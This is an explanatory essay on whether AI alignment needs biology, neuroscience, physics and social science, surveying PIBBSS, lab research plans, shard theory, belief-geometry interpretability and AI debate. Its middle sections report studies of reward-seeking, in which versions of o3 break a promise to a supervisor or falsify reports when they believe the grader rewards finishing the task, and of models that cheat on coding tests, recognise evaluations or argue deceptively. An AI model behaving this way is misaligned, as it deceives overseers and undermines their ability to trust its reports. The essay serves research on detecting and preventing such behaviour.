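# Does AI alignment need biology, complex systems and social science as well as machine learning?

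## What do the two sides disagree about?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society want. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing AI models. A smaller group argues that the field also needs biologists, neuroscientists, physicists, economists and lawyers, because their disciplines have studied intelligent behaviour in nature and society for far longer than anyone has studied it in machines. Other researchers look for mathematical proofs. The AI systems that worry all these researchers most do not exist yet, so they have to learn about those systems by studying something else.

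The experiments mostly concern language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that developers first train to predict text. The training program gives the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual word more likely. After many repetitions, developers train the network further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. In training from human feedback, people judge which of two answers is better, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. The reward can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another AI that grades behaviour against written principles. Nobody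 writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and OpenAI's chief scientist describes AI as "grown more than designed" (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*).

Such training can reward good behaviour only in the situations it covers, and Pachocki considers behaviour in new situations the fundamental challenge. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it keeps to general principles when instructions conflict or circumstances are unfamiliar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, gives an example of failure in which an AI confidently offers answers that it knows are wrong but that survive human scrutiny.

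### Three claims that people run together

The case for involving other disciplines contains three claims. The first is that understanding natural systems, such as evolution or the brain, helps explain how a single AI behaves. The second is that researchers must study the people and institutions around an AI, including who writes its principles, who judges its answers and who bears the consequences when it does harm. The third is that interactions among many AIs and people create problems that studying a single AI would not reveal.

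A person can accept one of these and reject the others. Shah and colleagues recognise "structural risks", harms that arise from interaction and that nobody could have prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment. They leave those risks out of their plan because the remedies often require new norms or institutions, and they rely on experiments for the rest. Pachocki compares research on the inside of a network to neuroscience, but warns that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process and may not generalise from human principles as a human would. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) borrows from aerospace and nuclear power the practice of using several layers of defence, and it invites public input on how models should behave, but it puts experience with real systems above theoretical principles. Doubts about whether a language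 model resembles a brain therefore don't weaken the case for involving safety engineers or political scientists.

### The argument for borrowing

Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, or PIBBSS, is a research programme that Nora Ammann co-founded in 2021. Its founding argument starts from the premise that nobody had yet built the AI that mattered most, so engineers could not test it and scientists could not observe it. Supporters of the programme compared this problem to the one the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum faced when he wrote a book on alien life with no aliens to observe. Kershenbaum reasoned from natural selection, which constrains a creature's behaviour more tightly than its appearance.

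The argument continues that existing systems offer a similar starting point. Animals, brains, languages and institutions adapt, learn, withstand disturbance and in some cases pursue goals. Advanced AI would share many of these properties, so results about these systems may also apply to it. Ammann called the work of applying such results to AI "epistemic translation". It requires someone who knows both fields in detail to find the concepts they share, check whether the comparison holds, and work out where it fails. Few alignment researchers had time to master a second discipline, and specialists in other fields knew little about alignment and had no professional reason to learn. PIBBSS therefore paid researchers with graduate-level experience to work with an alignment researcher, who proposed the project, for 12 weeks in the summer of 2022.

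One proposal came from evolutionary biology, which has two explanations for why organisms tolerate mutations and shocks. Robust designs may be so common among possible designs that random search tends to find one, or selection may favour robustness in response to mutations and a changing environment. AI training also searches a vast space of possible networks, which raises the similar question of whether it will find systems that stay correctable under disturbance by default or only if developers select for them. Another proposal concerned whether cheap computing power would favour many specialised AI services over one general system, since energy-rich ecosystems such as rainforests hold many species with simple ways of feeding.

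The founders expected some of this to fail. They worried most about shallow analogies, which would be useless at best and confuse people at worst. One example they had in mind was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, attacking forecasts that used comparisons with biology to estimate when advanced AI would arrive. They also foresaw that it would be hard to tell a deep analogy from a shallow one before putting a lot of work into it, and that researchers from distant fields might misunderstand each other. They expected pairing specialists with alignment researchers to help, because the specialist would point out crude ideas about biology and the alignment researcher would catch errors about AI. They also expected a few successes to make up for many failures.

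These safeguards relied heavily on the judgement of the pair and their colleagues. Whether a project went ahead depended on a mentor's enthusiasm, and the plan did not require projects to end in a claim that could be proved wrong by testing an actual AI model.

### The argument for experiments

Empiricists face the same lack of evidence, so they study present AI, which they consider the nearest thing to future AI. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) proposed to align the most capable models available, learn what worked, and build an AI that could help with the remaining problems. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to explore without experiments, and that people who try may focus on problems that never arise or miss large ones that do. Anthropic still saw a role for theory, but expected good experiments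 to make better theory possible. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's "Superalignment" team, described a four-year plan to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and to use it to solve the remaining problems.

The recent documents add assumptions about timing. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build very powerful AI by 2030, and unclear whether methods with general theoretical guarantees will be ready by then. They prefer methods that fit existing training procedures and that developers could apply at short notice. They also assume that capabilities will not jump far ahead of gradual increases in computing power and research effort. If so, developers can use each model to test the methods for the next one, and should discover flawed assumptions before the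 stakes become extreme. The plan covers systems that match or exceed 99 percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommended the plan as the best account of their team's vision, and reported a greater focus on getting safety work into production.

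In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, offered evidence that the approach works from one model to the next. Leike described automated auditing, in which one AI tries to lure a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models of that May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. A modest amount of training material aimed at preventing harmful actions by autonomous models reduced those actions to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave better for that reason. Leike judged the effect minor, partly because Opus 4.5 became less misaligned after Anthropic removed training data that had made it more aware of tests.

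Developers can now also hand part of the research to AI. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model with only a weak one as its teacher, a stand-in for the problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisor. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics (0.94) and, to a lesser degree, on coding (0.47), but it produced no statistically significant gain on a production model.

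Results had improved by August 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude had found remedies for ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The remedies closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The best ones also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 took 60 hours to close 65 percent of the gap in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Anthropic did not test whether such gains last through extensive further reinforcement learning. The company says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work overall, according to Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

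Outside disciplines therefore face a higher standard, because a borrowed idea now competes with hundreds of cheap automated trials. But new ideas are still needed. On sycophancy, 98 percent of Claude's proposals used one published technique, and in the April study the agents quickly settled on similar ideas unless the researchers gave them different starting points. One reader raised this problem in a reply to Leike, drawing on the sociology of science. The reader argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same mistake and fail to notice it.

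The empiricists acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Leike calls present work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models are better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement is too small to match the higher stakes. Pachocki sees no satisfactory theory of how training generalises and thinks one is unlikely to emerge soon without help from more powerful AI. This arguably makes testing more important than the alignment techniques themselves. But one of OpenAI's main tests, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less reliable as models improve.

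Empiricists and PIBBSS thus disagree mainly about how far evidence from today's models reaches. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that researchers can already work on the underlying challenges, such as how to oversee superhuman systems. Wiblin pushed back, and the two discussed why success with current models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. Lucas Teixeira, research director of PIBBSS in 2024, had made the related point that current networks are still stand-ins for future AI, though they may resemble it more closely than brains or markets do. The argument from missing evidence was stronger in 2022, when the available models could do little research of any kind. Part of the gap has since closed, but neither brains nor current language models give direct evidence about the remaining part, which Leike's "easy mode" describes.

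### The demand for a mechanism or a theorem

Formal researchers have a different doubt about borrowing from other fields, which is that an analogy proves nothing without a mechanism or a theorem. The robustness project is an example. Developers can expect training to find robust designs if such designs are common, but must select for them if they are rare. Training's resemblance to evolution doesn't show which is true. To find out, someone has to identify a mechanism at work in both training and evolution, or prove under what conditions a search finds robust designs and then check whether training meets those conditions.

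Several mathematical programmes described in Arb Research's 2025 "Shallow Review" of technical AI safety have aims that reflect this standard. Researchers in agent foundations want an account of goal-directed systems that applies whatever the systems are made of, with proofs of what is impossible and what is necessary. Others try to prove that a safety procedure would succeed given enough data, training time and network capacity.

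Proofs also rely on comparison, however, because a theorem about an idealised agent applies to a real network only if the network resembles the ideal in the relevant respects, and someone has to show that it does. The formal objection is a good reason to reject loose analogies, but not to ignore a biological mechanism that researchers can state precisely and look for in a network.

### How PIBBSS changed course

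Ammann came to share part of the empiricists' view. In 2024, after stepping down as leader, Ammann wrote about not being entirely happy with the programme's concrete research outputs after its first two years. Many theoretical ideas had seemed compelling but produced nothing tangible, because there was no feedback from the real world to correct them. PIBBSS kept its commitment to theory and to outside disciplines, but began to look for projects that could make testable predictions about real systems and eventually inform their design. The model case was Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics, a theory with roots in physics, to study what language models represent internally. PIBBSS also admitted some fellows with machine learning projects. Ammann wanted them to make up 10 to 15 percent of the fellows and would have started to worry above 20 percent.

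Ryan Kidd of MATS, another training programme for alignment researchers, feared the change would go too far. Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 and praised its record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. But the programme seemed to be drifting towards mainstream interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Kidd thought the field needed a reputable home for weird ideas that were individually unlikely to succeed but might prove critical if alignment turned out harder than expected. Teixeira answered that PIBBSS had updated its founding vision without abandoning it.

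Adam Scholl joined the exchange, doubting that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had relied on quick feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira replied that Carnot and Shannon had surely learned something from the industry of their time. A sceptic of foundational research expected its findings to go unused, whatever they were, because easier methods would probably be enough if AI advanced gradually, and there would be no time to use them if it advanced suddenly.

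PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, still recruits widely. It has invited applicants from ecology, linguistics, political theory and the humanities as well as mathematics and physics. In 2026 it ran a summer fellowship in London and opened its first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. It has counted more than 73 alumni, some of them now at Anthropic or the UK's AI Security Institute. It also advertised two-year posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability. Kidd's worry therefore looks half right, because the new research posts are close to mainstream concerns but the fellowship remains broad.

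### Who works on what, and how to judge it

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, its term for adjusting models through further training. Its estimates for the other approaches, given in full-time equivalents, are much smaller.

| Approach | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 |
| Reverse-engineering the inside of networks | 100–200 |
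| Tracing how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Comparing human and machine learning | 4 |
| Working out how the brain produces social instincts | 1–5 |
| Six programmes on multiple AIs, institutions and plural values | 40–65 in total |
| Proofs that safety procedures work in the limit | 5–10 |
| A general mathematical theory of learning agents | 3 |

These figures are rough, because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, may have counted some people in more than one row, and left out policy, which excludes most legal research. But the imbalance is too large to be explained by counting errors. A short list of successes from biology or economics may therefore reflect a shortage of people as much as a shortage of good ideas. The largest group also relies on assumptions that the smaller groups could examine. One that Arb Research lists is that models learn a broadly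 human-like set of concepts, which researchers who compare human and machine learning could investigate.

An outside discipline has helped if it has supplied a prediction, method or problem that machine learning work had not, and that holds up when checked. Staff numbers and the careers of alumni cannot settle this. Researchers check a prediction by measuring whether a trained network has a property that the borrowed theory implied and existing accounts did not. A method has to work better than what developers already use, on models of realistic size, because a large gain on small models can disappear in production, as Anthropic's April study showed. A new problem counts once someone has observed it in working AI systems or derived it from conditions that those systems demonstrably meet. A familiar finding under a biological or economic name does not count, and an analogy that inspired a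 researcher counts only if the research then produced one of these results.

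## Do evolution, the brain and physics explain how a trained AI behaves?

The best-known comparison between AI training and nature is with evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) builds on it. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes. Most organisms, such as plants, respond in ways that worked in the past. Humans plan and pursue goals, but those goals are things like food, comfort, status and love rather than passing on their genes, and people with access to contraception often choose sex without children.

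Hubinger and colleagues argued that AI training could have the same result. A training program searches for a network that scores well, and the network it finds may also search for ways to achieve some goal. Because that goal only has to produce high scores during training, it could differ from the one the developers intended, and the difference might appear only in new situations. A substitute goal may even be easier for the training program to find than the intended one. For example, an infant guided by genetic fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects its number of descendants, whereas pain gives an immediate signal.

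Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, objected in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Evolution shaped the genome, which sets up a learning process and an innate reward system. Each person then learns values during their lifetime. AI training adjusts the network directly, in response to the behaviour that developers score, so Pope thinks it corresponds to a person's lifetime learning. On this view, people like ice cream because their reward systems rewarded them for eating it, not because an old goal went wrong in a new environment.

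The objection weakens evolution as evidence about how often training will go wrong. It doesn't show that training is safe, because selecting on behaviour alone can't distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour. Learning within a human lifetime is also only partly reassuring. People with similar reward systems end up with very different values, and many refuse drugs that would strongly stimulate those systems.

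Experiments can now show, without relying on evolution as an example, that a trained agent can learn a goal its designers did not intend. In one well-known case, a game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied more than 100 training sequences and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They describe unintended goals as common outside the training conditions, and are trying to predict from an agent's training history which goals will appear. The example of human evolution cannot be used to make these predictions, because they concern particular training runs.

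### The mathematics of selection

Some equations from evolutionary theory also apply to AI training. Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how a type of organism spreads when it reproduces faster than average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that some reinforcement learning rules turn into this equation as their steps become very small. Researchers can then study those rules using what mathematicians know about the equation's solutions, including when they settle down, cycle or become chaotic.

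Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived another biological result, the Price equation, for language models. A trait here is any property that researchers can score in a model's answers, such as flattery. For each possible answer, let s be its trait score and ω the factor by which one training step changes its probability. The average trait level T then changes by

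ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

The first term is the covariance between the two quantities, which is positive when training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second term measures how the score of a given answer changes, and is zero for traits that can be read from the text alone. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 1.2 times as likely and every other answer 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.1, and the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 60 percent. This can happen even if flattery itself doesn't raise the reward, as long as flattering answers also tend to have some other trait that does.

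To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a language model with about half a billion adjustable numbers on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer from another person, but the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's running total closely matched the measured change.

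This match is unsurprising because the Price equation follows from the definitions in a few lines of algebra. Researchers need the model's probabilities after a training step to calculate it, so it accounts for a change that has already happened and doesn't forecast the next one. The experiment shows that a modest sample of answers is enough to estimate the terms, so developers could use the method to watch for unwanted traits during training. It is still unclear whether it would catch problems that ordinary testing misses.

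Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), led by Teun van der Weij, has a similar purpose. It introduces "Trait Selection Decomposition", a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and the team verified it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. Evolutionary theory also uses the terms "trait" and "selection", but that doesn't show that the mathematics came from biology.

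### Does reward create a wish for reward?

Shard theory, which Pope and Alexander Turner developed in 2022, came from Pope's preferred comparison, with a person's lifetime learning. It starts from an account of how people acquire values. When a small child drinks some juice, the innate reward system responds to the sugar, and the brain strengthens whatever led to the drink, such as reaching for a carton. The child gradually acquires a motive to get juice, which becomes active when juice is around, and other motives concerning friends, praise or play. Turner and Pope call these context-bound motives "shards", and none of them has to be a wish for reward itself.

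Turner argued that the same holds for AI. Reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but receiving reward does not by itself make an AI want it. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) gives a related description, in which patterns inside a network gain or lose influence through selection. One example, credited to Turner, is a cleaning robot with a pattern that makes it grab rubbish whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. This robot could earn a lot of reward without having any concept of reward.

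The rival possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader wants and acts on that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which is earning a high score through behaviour the designers did not intend. A simple game-playing program can reward-hack by exploiting a scoring flaw without having any concept of a score. A reward-seeking model may also behave exactly as intended, because it expects a grader to catch any cheating.

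This makes reward-seeking hard to detect, since a model that acts to help users and one that acts to get a good grade will often behave alike. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The model was reward-seeking to the extent that the copies' behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference. Other pairs of copies were trained on documents in which the grader's preference conflicted with that of OpenAI's leadership or with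 a fictional EU law.

The grader's average influence across 14 coding tests grew as training went on. The relative influence of users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

A second experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of trials in which it broke the promise.

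| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to its usual rate when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished, but almost never when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could falsify a report. They also examined two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, up from 2.

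Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents easily cheated environments differently from others, and that the difference grows during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

These results count against the strong form of shard theory, in which reward produces many motives but no wish to please the grader, but they fit a weaker form fairly well. The o3 effect was clear on short programming problems and on the promise test, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and longer coding exercises. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings. Pleasing the grader could therefore be one shard among many, and an unusually successful one because it is rewarded in almost every training task. The experiment does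 not show whether a model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other goal.

A theory that fits either outcome is of limited use to developers until it predicts when each will occur. *Physics of RL* predicts, from a mathematical toy model, that more varied training favours reward-seeking, because reasoning about reward carries over to new environments where habits learned in earlier ones may fail. With enough variety, reward-seeking becomes dominant in the model even if it starts out very rare. This could explain why developers might see more reward-seeking as they train on more kinds of task, though a toy model can't show how much variety a real system would need.

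The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. This result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. Their evidence of growth during training comes from a single run. So far, there is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking but little about how often it does.

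### What the brain might offer

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned alignment researcher, also starts from lifetime learning, but looks for the mechanism in the brain. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. The larger one, which includes the cortex, begins life with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world. The smaller one, mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that are specified by the genes and supply innate rewards, such as those for eating when hungry or escaping pain. An AI with this design would learn its own knowledge, but its developers would have to write its reward system. Byrnes fears that an obvious choice of reward would produce a highly capable AI with no concern for people, so he wants to know which innate circuits lead most humans to care about one another.

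Genes cannot refer directly to learned ideas. A brainstem circuit can respond to sweetness because nerves from the tongue reach it by a fixed route, but the thought that a friend is upset depends on cortical connections that differ from person to person. Byrnes suggests that innate detectors respond to crude cues such as faces and voices, and that the brain learns to predict the detectors' signals. Those predictions can then become active when someone merely thinks about another person, which gives the innate system something to reward or punish.

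If this is right, developers might build a similar mechanism into an AI, but they would need to check how it fails as well as how it works. For example, a system rewarded for thinking of people as happy could avoid thinking about unhappy people, as humans sometimes do.

The programme depends on future AI resembling the brain in the relevant ways. Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to learn continually from their own experience and to rely much less on imitating human text than today's language models do. Language models have advanced quickly and already carry out alignment experiments, which makes a change of design look less necessary than it did in 2022. But developers are also using far more reinforcement learning, and the o3 results show that what they reward matters. Byrnes's question about what a reward system should contain may therefore be useful even if the architecture he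 expects is never built. The proposed answer is still a hypothesis about the brain, and no one has yet shown that it works in a trained AI.

Patrick Mineault and colleagues surveyed a wider set of ideas in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They looked to the brain because people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without constantly hurting themselves, and cooperate. Some of the proposals would copy the brain, by modeling its sensory systems to make AI vision harder to fool, building virtual animals with simulated brains and bodies, or simulating neurons in biological detail. Others would use neuroscience to improve existing methods, by training AI partly on brain recordings, inferring what goals the brain's learning serves, designing AI around theories of human thought, or applying neuroscientists' tools to artificial networks.

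The roadmap acknowledges that many of its proposals need recordings from far more neurons, over longer periods and in more natural conditions, than laboratories had collected. Detailed simulation also needs maps of the connections in whole mammalian brains. This work takes years. Even a system that faithfully copied human abilities would not automatically show the restraint that people do.

The tools have transferred better to AI. In the 1990s Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that a program trained to describe natural images with only a few active elements at a time developed elements resembling cells in the visual cortex. Interpretability researchers now use a later version of this idea, the sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that describes a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from many thousands. The method works whether or not language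 models resemble brains, because it only requires that their activity can be broken down in this way.

### Physics and the shape of beliefs

Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, predicts what those internal activities should look like. It grew out of the study of how far anyone can predict a chaotic system. In the theory, an observer has two separate tasks: to learn the rules by which a system produces its data, and to keep working out which state the system is in.

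A machine has two hidden states, A and B. It prints 0 with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise prints 1. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1. An observer knows how the machine works but sees only the symbols, and initially thinks A and B are equally likely.

Suppose the first symbol is 0. The observer's belief in A rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

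The machine may now switch, so the observer's belief that it will be in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Another 0 would raise that belief to about 0.92, and a 1 would lower it to about 0.42. The observer can forget the symbols, because this number contains everything in them that helps predict the future.

With two hidden states, every belief is a point on a line between "certainly A" and "certainly B". With three, every belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. The rules of the process determine which points an ideal observer can reach. These points sometimes form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

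Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to guess the next symbol would contain this pattern, and tested the prediction in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), which PIBBSS supported. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a process with three hidden states. They recorded its activity, 64 numbers at each position in the text, and looked for a flat two-dimensional slice that matched the calculated beliefs. The slice they found contained the predicted fractal.

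A researcher with 64 numbers to choose from might be able to find any pattern by trying hard enough, so Shai and colleagues checked for this. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it was not built into the network from the start. A slice fitted to 20 percent of the data also worked on the other 80 percent. When they kept the fractal but randomly reassigned its points to different inputs, the match disappeared.

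A second process was a harder test because several of its 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. A network that tracked only the next symbol would not need to distinguish these beliefs. The trained network did distinguish them, though the researchers had to combine activity from all its layers to see it. Distances between the theoretical beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31 percent for differences in next-symbol predictions.

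This is the strongest result from the natural sciences discussed here. The theory predicted a complicated structure, and the researchers then found it in a trained network. But they had designed the processes and knew the hidden states, whereas nobody has a list of the hidden states for human language.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for similar structures without one. Simplex, the research organisation where Shai and Paul Riechers develop this approach, supported the work. Levinson used Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with about nine billion adjustable numbers. A sparse autoencoder had already broken the model's activity into 16,384 features. Levinson grouped features that seemed to work together and found 13 groups whose activity resembled a triangle or its three-dimensional equivalent. Three groups of randomly chosen features passed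 the same initial screen and served as controls.

A triangle might appear only because different features respond to different kinds of text, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the whole shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed at least one of the test's two versions, and two passed both. None of the controls passed either version.

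The next test was to push the model's activity towards one corner of a shape and see whether its writing changed as expected. Eight candidates qualified, with scores from 0.12 to 0.42. The three controls scored between 0.15 and 0.36, so most candidates did no better than random groups. The highest-scoring group seemed to distinguish first-, second- and third-person writing. It had also passed one version of the prediction test, but a separate model could not reliably recognise text from its second-person corner. The Gemma results are mixed and there were only three controls, so they are tentative evidence for belief geometry in real language models.

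This work could matter for safety if it lets researchers read what a model believes about its situation. In the o3 experiments, for example, the model's behaviour depended on what it believed about its grader. If developers could reliably tell whether a model thinks it is being tested, they could better interpret its good behaviour. But the candidate structures in Gemma concern grammar, formality and style, and researchers have not yet found one for a belief about being tested. Even if they do, they will still need to learn what the model is trying to achieve, since an honest model and a reward-seeking one could hold the same belief about a test and act on it differently.

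## What do social science, law and safety engineering add to training an AI?

Training from human feedback makes a model more likely to give the answers people prefer, so the model also picks up any mistake that people make consistently when they judge answers. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued that most AI safety researchers lacked the background to study those mistakes. They asked psychologists, economists, political scientists and others to help, because only experiments on people can show how well people judge an AI's answers.

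Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a proposed training method in which two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides which was more truthful and useful. For example, if someone asks where to go on holiday, one AI might propose Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller may never have thought about passports, but can still judge this exchange. Irving and Askell hoped that lying would lose against an equally capable opponent, so the AIs would learn to be honest even about questions the judge could not answer alone.

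Whether a debate between AIs produces good answers depends on the person judging it. A judge who drops a bias when it is pointed out will get better answers, but one who likes hearing it confirmed will train the AIs to exploit it. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and misleads those below it, but they did not know which side most people fall on.

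Language models could not yet argue well enough to test whether debate helps a human judge find the truth, so *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) proposed that people play the AIs. In one trial game, two debaters saw a picture of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it. Each could reveal a single pixel to the judge at the end. The honest debater usually won by forcing the liar to disagree about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. In a trial with computer science experts, the lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. OpenAI's announcement of the paper included a plan to hire social scientists full time.

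### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano led further experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed what they meant by ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules. For example, they let debaters question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, who would not know which part of the argument had come under attack. Human debaters could only approximate this. The researchers had no remedy, however, when a dishonest debater built a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. *Debate update* calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

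Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number from a cryptography challenge. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors, but finding them is far harder. A liar who denies that it has any can pick a number X and claim that there is no factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent can't tell which without finding a factor. The opponent can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a liar can say the same about a long, honest proof. Barnes and Christiano could construct hard-to-detect arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying.

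Irving and others had already raised the general problem in theory. The experiments showed that people could create it deliberately, in ordinary language, on many questions. This counts as a new, observed problem, though at that stage it had been observed only in people. Social science contributed the method of experimenting on people, but no existing psychological theory had predicted the result.

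A response came from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each of these a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because if Alice can't find it either, she can't tell which of his probabilities are wrong, and on average her challenges gain her almost nothing. The paper proves that Bob can do this with about as much computing power as Alice.

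The method also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. Her argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts must not overturn the conclusion. An argument built on many independent pieces of evidence can be stable, but a long chain of reasoning may not be. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be right. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 90 percent chance. Lowering the chance for each step to 99 percent reduces the chance for the whole argument to about 37 percent. Alice would lose with such an argument even if it were correct, and nobody knows how many important questions can be settled with stable arguments.

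The original proof also relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of its authors later corrected. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions from the UK's AI Security Institute, called the method untested and invited researchers to try it with people.

### How well do people judge AI debaters?

Once language models could argue, researchers no longer needed people to play the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debates between AIs about a text that the judge could not see. Human judges answered correctly 88 percent of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. AI judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. However, the debaters had evidence that the judges lacked, so some of the benefit may have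 come from seeing quotations from the text rather than from hearing both sides.

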